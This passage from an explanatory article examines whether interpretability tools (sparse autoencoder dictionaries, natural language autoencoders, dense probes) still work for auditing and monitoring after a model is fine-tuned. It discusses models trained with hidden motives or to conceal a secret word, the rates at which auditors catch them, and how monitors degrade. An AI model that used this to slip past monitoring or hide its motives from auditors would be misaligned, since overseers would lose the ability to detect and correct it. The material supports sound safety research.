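After fine-tuning, each neuron keeps its place in the network, so engineers can compare it directly with the same neuron in the old model. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with planted behaviours and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This suggests that old descriptions may still fit, but a neuron, like a feature, can become active on different text, so engineers still have to check the descriptions and thresholds they rely on. If the company switches to a model pretrained from scratch,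 none of the old descriptions apply.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

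Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs without seeing the training data that had planted it. Auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time. An NLA isn't restricted to a fixed list of features, which may be why it could express the connecting idea that the SAE lacked.

This flexibility takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the NLA's reinforcement learning took 576 GPU-hours (1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs), while an SAE for one layer of that model would take about 20 by the arithmetic used above. Reading activations also takes more compute. For a 7-billion-parameter model, writing 500 tokens takes about 6,500 times as many operations as running the SAE's encoder once. An NLA is therefore suitable for examining selected moments in a conversation but impractical for monitoring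 all of a company's traffic.

NLA explanations can also be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Statements about the model's beliefs are harder to check than statements about the text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the explanations less often mentioned that the model was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this doesn't show the model believed it was being tested, because an activation that represented only the prompt's artificial style would change in the same way.

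Whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs retraining depends on how much the model has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to fine-tuned models. For each of four original models, they used 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word. The table gives the average change in explained variance compared with the original model.

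| Model | Prompts about the secret word | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The NLAs mostly still worked after this light fine-tuning, except on Llama. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which had received further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, the old NLA was unusable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided every error by the original model's variance, so the gains in the table could come from fine-tuning making the activations more alike rather than from the NLAs fitting the new models better. For all but the Qwen models, the NLA did worse on prompts about the secret word than on neutral ones, so a company should test it on the subject of the fine-tuning.

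Longer training does not always help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some auditing scores later fell.

### Choosing by purpose

How much staleness the company can accept depends on what it uses the dictionary for.

| Purpose | What the old dictionary must still do | If it fails |
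|---|---|---|
| Exploring | suggest ideas that people can check in other ways | continue training it, and relabel the features people use |
| Steering | change the new model's output as intended, with few side effects | compute a new direction from the activations |
| Monitoring | catch enough labelled cases with few enough false alarms | reset the threshold, then try a dense probe |
| Arguing that a model is safe | reveal known problems of the same kind in the current model | adapt or retrain it, and add a method that doesn't depend on it |

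Arguing that a model is safe is the most demanding use of a feature dictionary because the argument relies on what auditors did not find. Finding no problem is weak evidence of safety if they would probably have missed one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden motive. If auditors would find such a motive 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8.6%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. The company can estimate the detection rate by planting similar problems in copies of its current model, though real problems may be harder to find than planted ones.

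Anthropic's plans suggest that monitoring will matter more. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to decompose models completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less.

For any of the four purposes, the company can work through the options from cheapest to most expensive:

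1. Write down the job and the minimum acceptable performance before looking at any results.
2. Test the old dictionary on that job with the current model and current text. If it passes, keep it.
3. If it fails, try a new threshold, label or choice of features.
4. If the job is to detect or steer something known, compare a method that needs no dictionary.
5. If the job still needs a dictionary, continue training the old one and repeat the test.
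6. Train a new SAE if the adapted one still fails and a new one does clearly better.

In step 6, the company can't know how well a new SAE would do without training one. If it has dictionaries at many layers, it can train a new SAE at the layer where the old one does worst and use the result to decide what to do about the others.

### When to test again

Three kinds of change should trigger new tests, even if the last results were good.

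- **New weights.** The engineers repeat the reconstruction test, with both the SAE's original model and the previous release as baselines, and check every monitor on its labelled prompts.
- **New compression.** They test the exact version that users will receive. A pass on the full-precision model doesn't cover a 4-bit copy.
- **New users.** A launch in another country or profession calls for labelled prompts from the new group, even though the weights are the same.

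User behaviour can also change gradually, without a launch. A monthly check of L0 and reconstruction on recent messages can reveal some of these changes. The monthly interval is a matter of judgement, and a service with fast-growing traffic may need more frequent checks.

### A worked case

Suppose the company has fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter assistant. It uses one dictionary for the "harmful request" alarm and for exploring unusual conversations. Before testing, it decides that the alarm must catch at least 90% of harmful prompts with false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless ones. For exploration, it wants explained variance within 3 percentage points of a new SAE's. The engineers then test on 200 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts that they did not use to set any threshold. These results are invented:

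| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, old SAE | 70% | 63% |
| Explained variance, after continued training | – | 68% |
| Explained variance, new SAE | – | 70% |
| Harmful prompts caught, old alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Harmful prompts caught, old feature with new threshold | – | 76% |
| Harmful prompts caught, repaired feature with new threshold | – | 85% |
| Harmful prompts caught, refitted dense probe | 98% | 98% |

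All the alarms and probes in the table keep false alarms within the limit. With 200 prompts, the margins of error are about 4 points for a detection rate of 92% and 6 points for 71%, so the alarm really has got worse. Resetting the threshold recovers only 5 of the 21 points, which means weaker activations explain little of the drop. The repaired feature does better but still misses the target. The refitted dense probe meets it comfortably, so the company should use the probe for its alarm.

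For exploration, the repaired dictionary is 2 points below the new SAE, which is within the limit. The company keeps the repaired dictionary and writes new labels for the features its analysts use, so it doesn't have to match 131,072 new features to the old ones. Although it has already paid to train the new SAE, it would still have to pay to label it.

A company has to choose the three limits itself, because the measurements don't determine them. A company willing to miss one harmful request in five could keep the repaired feature as its alarm. One with a million harmless prompts a day might find a false-alarm limit of 0.5% far too high, since it allows 5,000 false alarms daily. If it lowered the limit to 0.1%, it would have to set new thresholds and measure all the detection rates again, and the probe's lead over the repaired feature could change.
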